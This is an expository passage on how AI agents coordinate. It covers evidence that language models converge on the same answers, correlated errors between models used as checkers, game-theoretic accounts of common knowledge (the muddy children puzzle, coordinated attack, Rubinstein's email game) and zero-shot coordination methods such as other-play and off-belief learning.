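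In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, challenged both the measure and the description. Their main complaint concerns the point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues set their scores beside those for answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two writers who stick to the same topic would beat that. (Jiang and colleagues describe these scores as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.)

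Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. The typical similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Schaeffer and colleagues treat 0.8 as the original study's threshold for convergence, and between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded it, depending on how the ideas were sorted. Answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs. So an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

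Embedding scores are a poor measure of coordination. A river and a thief can score above 0.8 and still be a mismatch for two agents that need to name the same thing. Counting the ideas themselves comes closer to an agreement rate, and the two sides hardly differ on this measure. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model list what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the answers they obtained from the original study, which came from 43 models, and in 80.5 per cent of those they collected from 15 mostly newer models. Two answers drawn at random would both contain a river about 81 per cent of the time in the first set and 65 per cent in the second. Weaving, the supposed second cluster, appeared in only 3.3 per cent of the original answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, so agreement on most subjects is probably lower.

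Neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made a partial comparison in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, giving 23 open-weight models 390 prompts in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered. The average similarity was 0.750 between responses from different models and 0.657 between responses from different people. Models were more alike than people in every language except Basque, in which some of the smaller models wrote incoherent text unlike the other responses.

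Each prompt had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were about four times as long. Length does not seem to explain why a single model repeats itself more than people repeat each other, because that gap barely shrank when Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters. The gap of 0.093 between models and people is less certain, because they compared different models with each other using only one kind of embedding. But it is consistent with the result for one-word answers, where two models that were just picking matched more than twice as often as two people.

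### Why models share answers

The most likely source of shared salience is the overlap in training text. A model whose training text mentions roses far more often than hydrangeas will tend to name a rose, and so will another model trained on much the same text. This would also explain why models and people agree on many answers, since people wrote most of the text. The river, for example, may be a common answer among models because writers have long favored it.

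After this first stage of training, developers train a model further on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its output, which is called post-training. Developers use similar methods and tend to reward similar qualities. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work by Robert Kirk and others, who found that training on human preferences reduces the variety of a model's answers compared with training on examples alone.

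Post-training can strengthen an answer that models already share, or it can split the models into camps. Suppose two models have learned from the same text and each, when asked for a flower, says rose 50 per cent of the time, tulip 30 per cent and daisy 20 per cent. They agree 38 per cent of the time. If post-training makes both say rose 90 per cent of the time, tulip 8 per cent and daisy 2 per cent, they agree 82 per cent of the time. But if one developer's post-training instead makes its model say tulip 90 per cent of the time, rose 8 per cent and daisy 2 per cent, the two models agree only 14 per cent of the time, although each still agrees with a copy of itself 82 per cent of the time. Ballestero and colleagues' results show both patterns, with near-unanimity on Toyota and a division between A and E.

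Nobody has separated these causes in models from competing developers, partly because the developers do not publish their training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use the same data suppliers, or that one model's output may end up in another's training text, but they tested neither idea. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model handles a language, the more it repeats itself in that language compared with people. They also found more variety in the OLMo 2 and Mistral models, and speculate that their developers steer them less heavily after the first stage of training. If so, the models that write best may also be the most predictable to each other.

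The similarity does not appear to be declining. Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models included several from 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Repeated answers from a single model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models.

### When models should differ

Some tasks reward agents for making different choices. Two agents searching for the same fault will cover more ground if they start in different places, and a second opinion is more useful if it does not simply repeat the first. In the simplest game of this kind, two players each give an answer, and both win if the answers differ. A player who picks one of 26 letters at random will win 25 times out of 26, whatever the other player does, while two players whose answers always match will lose every time.

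In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, people came close to this ideal, but models did less well, especially when paired with copies of themselves. Google's Gemma 3 27B responded almost as if the task had not changed, matching its copies 93 per cent of the time when it was supposed to differ from them. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, matched its copies 11 per cent of the time.

Most of the models understood the task and reasoned in writing about how to find something obscure, but they often chose the same obscure answer. A third of the answers to the letter question were Q, and 30 per cent of the answers to the month question were September. For the city, Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each received 17 per cent. An unusual answer is not a safe choice if every model looks for one in the same way. People's answers varied much more, and their most common letter made up only 7 per cent of the total.

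When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one from its list at random, agreement fell to 12 per cent between copies of a model and 4 per cent between different models, which is as good as people managed. The models evidently knew enough answers and could choose among them fairly randomly, but seldom did so unless told to.

Two other remedies were less successful. One was to change the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it to the maximum lowered agreement under every instruction, but not by a statistically significant amount, and people were still better at differing. Lowering it made models agree more, so they became better at matching and worse at differing. Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas, asking the model in each run to answer on behalf of a person of a particular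 age, occupation and background. Among pairs drawn from all the models, the personas made matching worse and did not improve differing.

Pairs of models that agreed most when they were just picking also tended to agree most under both other instructions. The similarity that helps two models settle on a common format therefore makes them less useful as independent checks. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults, only 1 per cent will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10 per cent will when they miss the same faults, so the second checker adds nothing.

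The experiment is only indirect evidence about checking, because two models can name the same letter without being prone to the same mistakes. But Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Kim and others found that when two language models both get a question wrong, they are highly likely to give the same wrong answer. Anyone who takes their agreement as confirmation would then be most misled when a check was needed. Using models from different developers should help, since different models failed to differ only a third as often as copies did, but it cannot remove errors that the models all learned from the same text.

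## When coordination needs common knowledge

In most of the matching games so far, a player who guesses wrong misses a reward but loses nothing else. Other joint actions are riskier. Suppose that Alder's and Birch's agents use the same online service. If the service develops a fault, they can move their work to a backup, which runs properly only if both move. An agent that moves alone cuts off its own users and gains nothing. Both agents may know about the fault and know that moving together is the right response, yet still stay where they are. Alder's agent may doubt that Birch's agent knows about the fault, or may suspect that Birch's agent has the same doubt about Alder's. Common knowledge of the fault would rule out all such doubts.

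### More than everyone knowing

The game theorist Robert Aumann gave Lewis's idea of common knowledge a mathematical definition in 1976. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), Halpern and Moses number its levels. At level 1 everyone knows the fact, at level 2 everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

An old puzzle about muddy children shows that the higher levels make a practical difference. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. If Alice's forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and known immediately that he was muddy. He said no, so Alice knows that she must be muddy too. Bob reasons the same way.

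Halpern and Moses prove that without the father's announcement that someone is muddy, the children would go on saying no forever, even though each could already see a muddy forehead. Before he speaks, Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows someone is muddy. The announcement supplies this second level of knowledge. It would have been useless if he had told each child in secret. In general, k muddy children need k levels.

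Aumann's definition replaces the endless list of levels with a single test, which Halpern and Moses express as a diagram. The diagram shows every situation that might be the real one, with a link between any two that somebody in the group can't tell apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in the real situation and in every situation connected to it by a chain of links. In the puzzle, Alice can't tell "both muddy" from "only Bob muddy". If only Bob were muddy, he couldn't tell that from "neither muddy". Two links therefore connect the real situation, "both muddy", to "neither muddy", so "at least one is muddy" is not common knowledge until the father rules out "neither muddy".

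### Two generals and a messenger

Sending messages is a poor way to create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses explain why with the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals are camped on separate hilltops above an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose, so neither will attack without being sure the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

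General A sends a messenger to General B with the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B realises that A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but B doesn't know whether it did. Each successful trip adds one level of knowledge but leaves the latest sender unsure whether their message arrived.

More trips cannot solve the problem, even on a night when the messenger always gets through. If any plan guaranteed a joint attack, one such plan would need the fewest deliveries. In that plan, the general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a plan with one fewer delivery would also work, which contradicts the assumption that this plan needs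 the fewest. A plan with no deliveries can't work either, because B would never hear of the attack.

Halpern and Moses generalise this result, showing that if a channel may lose messages, no exchange over it can make a new fact common knowledge. They also show that, strictly speaking, parties on a practical computer network can't achieve common knowledge even when every message arrives, because they would all have to reach it at the same instant, which the network can't guarantee.

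Computer networks nevertheless coordinate all the time, because few tasks need the guarantee that the generals want. Halpern and Moses describe weaker conditions that real systems can often meet, in which the parties are certain to act eventually, or within a fixed time of each other. An agent can also accept some risk of acting alone, which the generals refuse to do.

### How much risk an agent can accept

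Let moving to the backup together pay each agent 1, let moving alone cost the agent L, and let staying pay 0. If Alder's agent thinks that Birch's will move with probability q, then moving is worth q − (1 − q)L on average. This is more than 0 only if

q > L/(1 + L).

If L is 2, an agent should move only when it is more than 67 per cent sure that the other will, and if L is 9, only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. The earlier choice between a joint format and a private log is equivalent to L = 1, which gives the same threshold of one half.

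When L is 0, the threshold is also 0, so any chance of a match makes it worth trying. The choice among JSON, XML and CSV is like this, because each agent has to file something and a mismatch is no worse than not trying. An agent in that position only needs to pick the option its partner is most likely to pick, and doesn't need to know what its partner knows. Salience alone can be enough to identify that option.

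If a partner names an option with probability q, acting on that option is worthwhile as long as L is below q/(1 − q), so the salient option has to be more reliable as L rises. The answers Ballestero and colleagues collected from language models trying to match give an idea of how reliable a salient option can be.

| Most common answer | Share of models' answers | L must be below |
|---|---|---|
| City: Paris | 53% | 1.1 |
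| Positive number: 1 | 79% | 3.8 |
| Colour: blue | 82% | 4.6 |
| Flower: rose | 94% | 16 |
| Car maker: Toyota | 98% | 49 |

With L at 9, an agent could safely rely on "rose" but not on "blue". But these figures come from a test in which the models had to answer and a mismatch did no harm. When agents can choose not to act, the partner also has a threshold and will act only if it is sure enough of what the first agent will do. The probability q then depends on what each agent believes about the other's beliefs, and it can fall sharply even when both have excellent information.

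### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned the generals' problem into a game whose players are willing to take risks. In his argument, as applied to the two agents, the shared service has a fault with probability 0.49, a figure from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and only Alder's agent can detect it. If there is a fault, Alder's mail program automatically sends a message to Birch's, and the two programs then automatically acknowledge each message they receive until one is lost. Each message is lost with probability e. An agent can see only how many messages its own program has sent. An agent that moves when there is no fault loses L, whatever the other agent does.

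Consider an agent whose program has sent a message and received no reply. Either its own message got lost, which has probability e, or the message arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − e)e. Given the silence, the probability that its own message got lost is

e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e).

When an agent gets no reply, the probability that its own message was lost is always more than one half, because a reply can get lost only if the message before it arrived. If one message in ten goes missing, this probability is 0.526. If L is 2, an agent moves only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that the other will move.

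1. If Alder's program has sent nothing, there is no fault, and Alder's agent stays.
2. If Birch's program has received nothing, there is probably no fault. The probabilities are 0.51 for no fault and 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049 for a fault whose first message got lost, so Birch's agent is 91 per cent sure that there is no fault. It stays.
3. If Alder's program has sent one message and had no reply, there is a 52.6 per cent chance that Birch's agent has heard nothing and will stay, by step 2. The chance that Birch's agent will move is therefore at most 47.4 per cent, which is below 67. Alder's agent stays, although it knows that there is a fault.
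4. If Birch's program has sent one acknowledgement and heard nothing more, there is a 52.6 per cent chance that the acknowledgement got lost. Alder's agent will then stay, by step 3. Birch's agent stays too.
5. The same reasoning applies after two messages from each side, then three, and so on without end.

The agents never move, however many messages get through, and making the channel more reliable doesn't help. If only one message in a hundred is lost, an exchange delivers 99 messages on average before it stops, which gives the agents dozens of levels of knowledge about the fault. But the agent that sent the last message still thinks it slightly more likely than not that this message was the one lost. Rubinstein called this state "almost common knowledge" and showed that its effects can be very different from those of common knowledge.

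*Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and in larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. But the result depends on L, the loss from acting alone. If L were 0.5, the threshold would be 33 per cent, and Alder's agent could move at step 3 on a 47.4 per cent chance. The unravelling requires L to be greater than 1 − e, so in practice the loss from acting alone must be about as large as the gain from acting together.

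The endless acknowledgements also contribute to the failure to coordinate. If Alder's program sends one message and Birch's program never replies, then with L at 2 and one message in ten going missing, Alder's agent is 90 per cent sure that its message arrived, so it moves. Birch's agent moves if it receives the message, so both move in 90 per cent of faults. If Birch's program sends one acknowledgement and the exchange ends there, Alder's agent will move only if it receives the acknowledgement, and the success rate falls to 81 per cent. Each additional acknowledgement that an agent expects can also fail to arrive, which gives the agent a reason to stay. With a limit of n messages, the best possible success rate is therefore 0.9 to the power n, which approaches zero as n grows.

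### Common p-belief

The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that a useful approximation to common knowledge requires common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on through every level. Common p-belief allows some doubt at each level but extends through all of them, whereas the certainty of Rubinstein's agents stops after finitely many levels. According to *Beyond unison*, a paper on joint music-making that draws on this work, common p-belief with p close to 1 supports approximately the same equilibrium behaviour as common knowledge.

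Monderer and Samet also gave a way to check for common p-belief without going through the levels one at a time. A fact is common p-belief if an event has happened that, whenever it happens, leads everybody to assign probability at least p to the event and at least p to the fact.

In the version with a single message, the event is "there is a fault and Alder's message about it arrived". Whenever this happens, Birch's agent is certain of it and Alder's agent is 90 per cent sure. The fault is therefore common 0.9-belief, which is above the 67 per cent threshold for L = 2, so the agents can move together. For L = 9 it only equals the threshold, and the agents would need a better channel. In the endless exchange, the fault is never common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because an agent waiting for a reply always thinks its partner is more likely than not to be one message behind.

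Telling both agents at the same time is another remedy. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator to Rubinstein's game who informs both players in the same way. The players can then choose the risky joint action if messages fail rarely enough, and the acceptable failure rate depends on the payoffs. In the backup example, suppose a monitoring service sends each agent its own alert, and each alert is lost independently with probability e. When an agent receives its alert, the probability that its partner also received one is 1 − e. The agent can move if e is below 1/(1 + L), which is one third when L is 2 and one tenth when L is 9.

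### Small doubts about the payoffs

Doubts about payoffs can spread in the same way as doubts about messages. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied this in 1993 using what they called global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs.

Suppose neither agent knows exactly how much it would lose by moving alone, and each has its own estimate of this loss, L. Each agent will move if its estimate is below some cut-off and stay if it is above. An agent whose estimate is at the cut-off has no reason to think its partner's estimate is higher rather than lower, so it gives even odds that its partner will move. Moving breaks even when the probability that the partner moves is L/(1 + L), which equals one half when L = 1, so the cut-off must be at L = 1. The argument also requires each agent to allow for extreme cases in which moving, or staying, would be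 best whatever the other did.

If L were common knowledge, both moving and both staying would be equilibria for any positive L. With a tiny error in the estimates, only one of these remains an equilibrium. Game theorists call it the risk-dominant one, in which each makes the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to move or stay.

People don't follow this rule closely. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, combined eight earlier stag hunt experiments with a new one. Participants chose the stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for them to choose it. A developer can therefore use the size of L as a guide to how hard coordination will be, but can't use it to predict with certainty what an agent's partner will do.

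### Do conventions need common knowledge?

Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether common knowledge belongs in Lewis's definition of a convention. One objection is that the requirement is too cognitively demanding. *Analysis of the cognitive processes involved in creating and sustaining cooperative group activity* describes the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's argument that children between one and four can take part in openly shared activities before they are good at reasoning about other minds. Others reply that even one-year-olds may be better at such reasoning than she supposes.

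In 2003 Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden published a reconstruction of Lewis's theory that goes some way to meeting this complaint. On their reading, Lewis required people to have reasons for the higher-level beliefs, whether or not they ever form them. Suppose that a shared log shows both agents that last month's reports were in JSON. Three things then have to be true:

1. Each agent has reason to believe that the other has seen the log too.
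2. The log gives each agent reason to expect JSON next month.
3. Each agent has reason to believe that the other draws the same conclusions from the log as it does.

Every higher level follows from these. Alder's agent has reason to believe that Birch's agent expects JSON, and that Birch's agent has reason to believe the same of Alder's. Neither agent has to work through the series.

The third condition is hard for agents from different developers to meet. One agent may conclude from the log that the format is JSON, while another concludes that it is whatever the larger firm used last time. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* describes a similar restriction on common ground, the information that people can treat as shared. If A has privately found out that B is from New Zealand, A can infer that B knows the name of the country's prime minister. But this conclusion isn't common ground, because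 B can't know that A has reached it. It can become common ground once B tells A where she is from. Similarly, an agent that secretly identifies the language model behind its partner can better predict what the partner will do, but the partner can't count on that.

The game theorist Ken Binmore rejected Lewis's requirement in 2008. He argued that a fact can hardly ever become common knowledge in a large society, yet large societies have plenty of conventions. He also argued that the players in Rubinstein's game fail to coordinate because of an unnecessary simplifying assumption, so their failure without common knowledge doesn't support Lewis.

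The philosopher Harvey Lederman went further in 2018 and argued that people never have common knowledge. Suppose two people are looking at a boat, and its mast seems three metres tall to each of them. Because eyesight is slightly imprecise, the first person can't rule out that the mast looks a little shorter to the second. If it did, the second person couldn't rule out that it looks a little shorter still to the first. Enough of these steps lead to a mast of less than one metre. So it isn't common knowledge that the mast is taller than one metre, although both people can easily see that it is.

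Lederman also proposed a way out of the electronic mail game: drop the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. Suppose each side has received ten messages and Alder's agent is waiting for another. Alder's agent is sure that Birch's agent will move if Alder's last message arrived. If the message was lost, strict reasoning would keep Birch's agent from moving, but Birch's agent might not reason that far. With L at 2 and one message in ten going missing, Alder's agent should move if it thinks there is more than a 37 per cent chance that Birch's agent would move despite the lost message. Two agents may therefore coordinate where perfect reasoners would fail, if each suspects that the other won't follow the argument to its end.

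Binmore's position is stronger for conventions that are already in use. A driver who has seen thousands of cars keep to the right can be nearly certain that the next one will too, whatever its driver believes about her. Coordination doesn't even require beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, mention corals that use the full moon as a cue to release their eggs and sperm at the same time. Lewis's requirement matters more when a risky action has no track record, because each party then has to predict the other's action from what the other knows.

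Some tasks need common knowledge if the parties insist on a guarantee. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) study what agents must know about each other's strategies, the rules by which they choose their actions. In one situation in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hidden information, a player can safely make a certain move only if he knows that his partner knows his strategy, which is a finite requirement. But they show that in the binary consensus problem, where all the agents must agree on one of two values, the strategies must be common knowledge.

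### The butcher and the baker

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested whether people treat common knowledge differently from other shared information. Participants imagined being a butcher or a baker, who could each work alone for a guaranteed profit or make hot dogs together. Working together paid more only if both chose it and the day's price for hot dogs was high enough. The four experiments included 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

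The researchers varied how people learned the price. Some heard it from a messenger and did not know whether their partner had heard it (private knowledge). Others also learned that their partner knew the price, and a third group learned that their partner knew that they knew it (two kinds of shared knowledge). The last group heard the price over a loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge.

*Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that about 10 per cent of people with private knowledge chose to work together, compared with just under half of those with shared knowledge. Thomas gave slightly higher figures, about 15 and 50 per cent, to Medical Xpress (2015). More people chose to work together when a loudspeaker made the information common knowledge than with either kind of shared knowledge.

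A 2019 replication by Peters and others, with 247 participants, found the same order but smaller differences, according to FORRT's entry on *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* in an online atlas of replications.

| What participants knew | Chose to work together |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge | 39% |
| Shared knowledge, lower level | 43% |
| Shared knowledge, higher level | 55% |
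| Common knowledge | 70% |

The replication excluded 345 people, more than it kept, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution. If both partners chose at these rates, they would work together 49 per cent of the time with common knowledge and 15 per cent with private knowledge. Even with common knowledge, one partner would work on the joint product alone 42 per cent of the time.

In Rubinstein's game, extra levels of knowledge don't help unless there are infinitely many. In the replication, however, more participants took the risk with each added level. They seem to have treated the additional knowledge as evidence that their partner would join in, as the threshold rule recommends, without reasoning back through every level of doubt. Language models may not react to such differences in knowledge, because they may not track what a partner knows the way people do.

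### Public events

The loudspeaker worked because everyone who heard it could tell that everyone else had heard it too. The political scientist Michael Chwe argued in 2001 that this explains much about public rituals. In *Beyond unison*'s summary of his view, rituals generate common knowledge, which people need to solve a coordination problem with several possible solutions because private information, however accurate, isn't enough. De Freitas and colleagues cite Chwe's work for the example of a prominent advertisement for a new technology standard. Each viewer can tell that many others have seen it, which matters to anyone who would adopt the standard only if others did.

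An event can be striking without being public in this sense. De Freitas and colleagues describe residents of an apartment building who each peer through a gap in the curtains and see someone vandalising the courtyard. They all know about it, but none of them knows that the others do. If they had stood in the courtyard together, each would have seen the others watching.

The researchers also tested whether people draw the right conclusions from public events. In one study, 57 people watched cartoons in which two security guards, Sally and Edward, saw someone spill coffee in a library. In the public version the guards stood in full view of each other, and in the private version bookshelves hid them from each other. The participants then read a sentence with 18 levels of "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realises". Such a sentence is too hard to follow, so they chose among three commentators: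 one who thought the guards' mutual knowledge went on however long the sentence became, one who thought it didn't, and one who had no idea. For the public spill, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed with the first commentator, compared with 17.5 per cent for the private one.

So people seem to recognise common knowledge from the setting, without building it up level by level. They also see it where it doesn't exist, as the 17.5 per cent show. De Freitas and colleagues admit that two of the three made a similar mistake while designing the questions, by crediting a character with one level of knowledge too many. An agent that mistakes a private alert for a public one may act alone as a result.

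Shared memory is the software equivalent of standing in the same courtyard. Halpern and Moses point out that when several processors share a memory and base their knowledge on its contents, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge among them all. If Alder's and Birch's agents both have to read the same incident log before they act, and both are built to assume that the other does so, an entry in the log can create common knowledge, as the father's announcement does. Two separate alerts cannot do this, even if their wording is identical.

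Halpern and Moses also describe how membership in a community can create common knowledge without a shared event. Every licensed driver knows what a red light means, and knows that other licensed drivers know it, because all members of that community learn it. The equivalent for software is information that developers put into every agent before it joins a network. Competing developers would each need reason to believe that the others had included it, which a law or published standard might provide. A notice on Alder's own website would do little unless Alder's agent could rely on Birch's agent having read it, and Birch's agent could rely on Alder's agent expecting this.

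## Learning rules that avoid arbitrary conventions

Developers have to agree on what information to share before they can build it into every agent. They would need less agreement if their training methods avoided arbitrary conventions. Researchers have studied such methods mainly in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to take the actions that earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the agent can observe.

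### How agents develop private codes

Developers usually train cooperative agents in self-play, where agents learn alongside the partners they will later work with. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In such games one side's gain is the other's loss, and all optimal policies do equally well against an optimal opponent, so it doesn't matter which one the training finds, though it can matter a great deal in a cooperative game.

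*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small game. Alice can see whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a barrier, tries to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal to Bob without penalty by turning a lamp on or leaving it off. She can also remove the barrier for a 5-point penalty, or end the game for a guaranteed 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which gains 0.5 points.

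The lamp means nothing at the start of training. If Alice, while trying out actions, happens to turn it on slightly more often for dogs, Bob does slightly better by guessing "dog" when it is on. That gives Alice a reason to turn it on for dogs even more often, and soon the pair earns 10 points every time. In another training run, the lamp may come to mean "cat" in the same way. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs and matched every Alice with every Bob. About half of the combinations earned 10 points, and the rest lost 10.

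Larger games allow more elaborate codes. In Hanabi, two players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Each card played correctly scores a point, up to 25, and three mistakes end the game.

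In 2020, Hu and colleagues examined Hanabi agents trained in self-play with a method called SAD. One agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs.

### The lever game

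The zero-shot coordination problem is to avoid such failures when developers share only a learning rule, a procedure that takes in a game and produces a policy. Each developer separately trains a whole team and keeps one member, and then agents from different developers play together. Treutlein and colleagues formalized the problem by giving each developer a randomly relabeled copy of the game. The best learning rule has the highest average score when every developer uses it.

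Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair trained in self-play settles on one of the nine and receives 1 every time. But without labels, agents can't tell those nine apart, so agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9 and receive about 0.11 on average. They would receive 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever.

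Self-play would never select the odd lever, because in training it pays less than the others. A level-1 player in the cognitive hierarchy model would also avoid it if she expects her partner to choose at random from all ten, since a lever that pays 1 is then worth 0.1 to her and the odd one 0.09. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well against many self-play agents would also choose among the nine. The odd lever is the right choice only for players who expect each other to look for an option that both can identify because it stands out, as Leeds did among the tourist cities. For these players, it would remain the right choice at any payoff above 0.11.

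### Other-play

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a learning rule called other-play. It looks for the pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, that maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

J is the expected return, the average total reward that two policies earn together. φ is a symmetry, a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the second player's policy after that relabelling. Φ is the set of all the game's symmetries, which are weighted equally in the average. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), with no relabelling.

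In the lever game, the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling the nine levers that pay 1. If both policies pull lever 3, their self-play return is 1, but after a random shuffle the second player pulls lever 3 one time in nine, so their other-play return is 0.11. No shuffle moves the lever that pays 0.9, so two policies that pull it earn 0.9 under either measure. If each policy pulls that lever with probability p and otherwise chooses evenly among the nine, their average return is 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9, which is highest when p = 1.

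Other-play shuffles the labels separately for each agent at the start of every training game. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so one agent may see red cards where its partner sees blue ones. A code that gives red a special meaning then fails during training, so the agents don't learn it.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether its own cards were playable.

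| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-play greatly improved performance in cross-play and barely reduced it in self-play. But card prediction alone improved cross-play even more. Hu and colleagues think it encouraged agents to act on what they actually knew about their cards, which would make them less likely to rely on codes of any kind.

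They also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best other-play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. The members averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, and the other-play agent's team scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. The test was small, but nobody had told the players anything about how either agent worked.

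### When other-play has more than one answer

Other-play doesn't eliminate all private codes. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours can't disrupt this code, because the code treats all colours alike.

Treutlein and colleagues showed that the problem lies in other-play itself. Hu and colleagues had argued that no learning rule could do better than other-play when all developers used it, but their proof assumed that each game had only one best policy under other-play. In Treutlein and colleagues' counterexample, two players twice choose between two identical levers. They gain 1 point for each match, lose 1 for each mismatch, and see each other's first choice before making the second.

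The players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Repeating and switching are both optimal under other-play, with an average return of 0.5, because the first round is worth 0 on average and half the time the players go on to earn 1 in the second. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average return is −0.5. If half of all agents repeat and half switch, the average over all pairs is 0, the same as choosing at random throughout.

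Treutlein and colleagues proposed to fix other-play with a shared tie-breaking rule. Each developer trains several policies with other-play, up to 32 in their experiments, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring policy. A neural network with fixed random settings computes the score from the record of a game. Before scoring, the method replaces the labels in the record with numbers in order of appearance, so that "left, left, right" and "right, right, left" both become "0, 0, 1". In two small games, agents chosen this way came close to the best possible cross-play score.

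The repair works only if all the developers use the same random network, which is as arbitrary as agreeing on a lever. Treutlein and colleagues conceded this and concluded that the formal problem did not capture the aim of zero-shot coordination, which is to avoid such agreements. A preference for simple plans would be less arbitrary and might favour repeating over switching. But Treutlein and colleagues also described a game in which other-play always has the same player change levers after a mismatch. Neither player is the obvious one to change, so it would be more sensible for both to choose at random. Other-play rules out that plan, so a tie-break cannot select it.

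### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in the 2021 paper, instead controls what agents read into each other's actions. If a Hanabi player hints that a card is green, her partner knows that it is green, whatever her habits are. This is grounded information. A pair that hints colours only for playable cards can also infer that the card is playable, but this inference may fail with a new partner. The method works as follows:

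1. Start with a policy π₀, normally one that acts completely at random.
2. Whenever an agent has to act, estimate the hidden facts, such as its own cards, as if π₀ had chosen all the moves so far. A random player's hints carry no hidden message, so only grounded information counts.
3. For each possible action a, estimate the return Q(a) if all players use the new policy, π₁, from then on.
4. Have π₁ choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). When the number T is small, it nearly always chooses the action with the highest estimate.

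In theory, these steps lead to the same π₁ in every training run. No choices follow the last move of a game, so the estimates for that move depend only on π₀ and the rules. Those estimates determine π₁ at the last move, which determines the estimates for the move before, and so on back to the start. Self-play has no such fixed starting point, because a signal's meaning depends on the policy the agents are still learning.

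In the lamp game, Bob treats the lamp as if Alice had set it at random. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the lamp, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier. She removes it, and all ten runs in the experiment learned to do this and earned 5 with any partner. A shared code would have earned 10. A level-1 Alice would earn only 1, because she would expect Bob to act at random even after seeing the pet. Removing the barrier would then be worth about −4.8 to her, so she would end the game instead.

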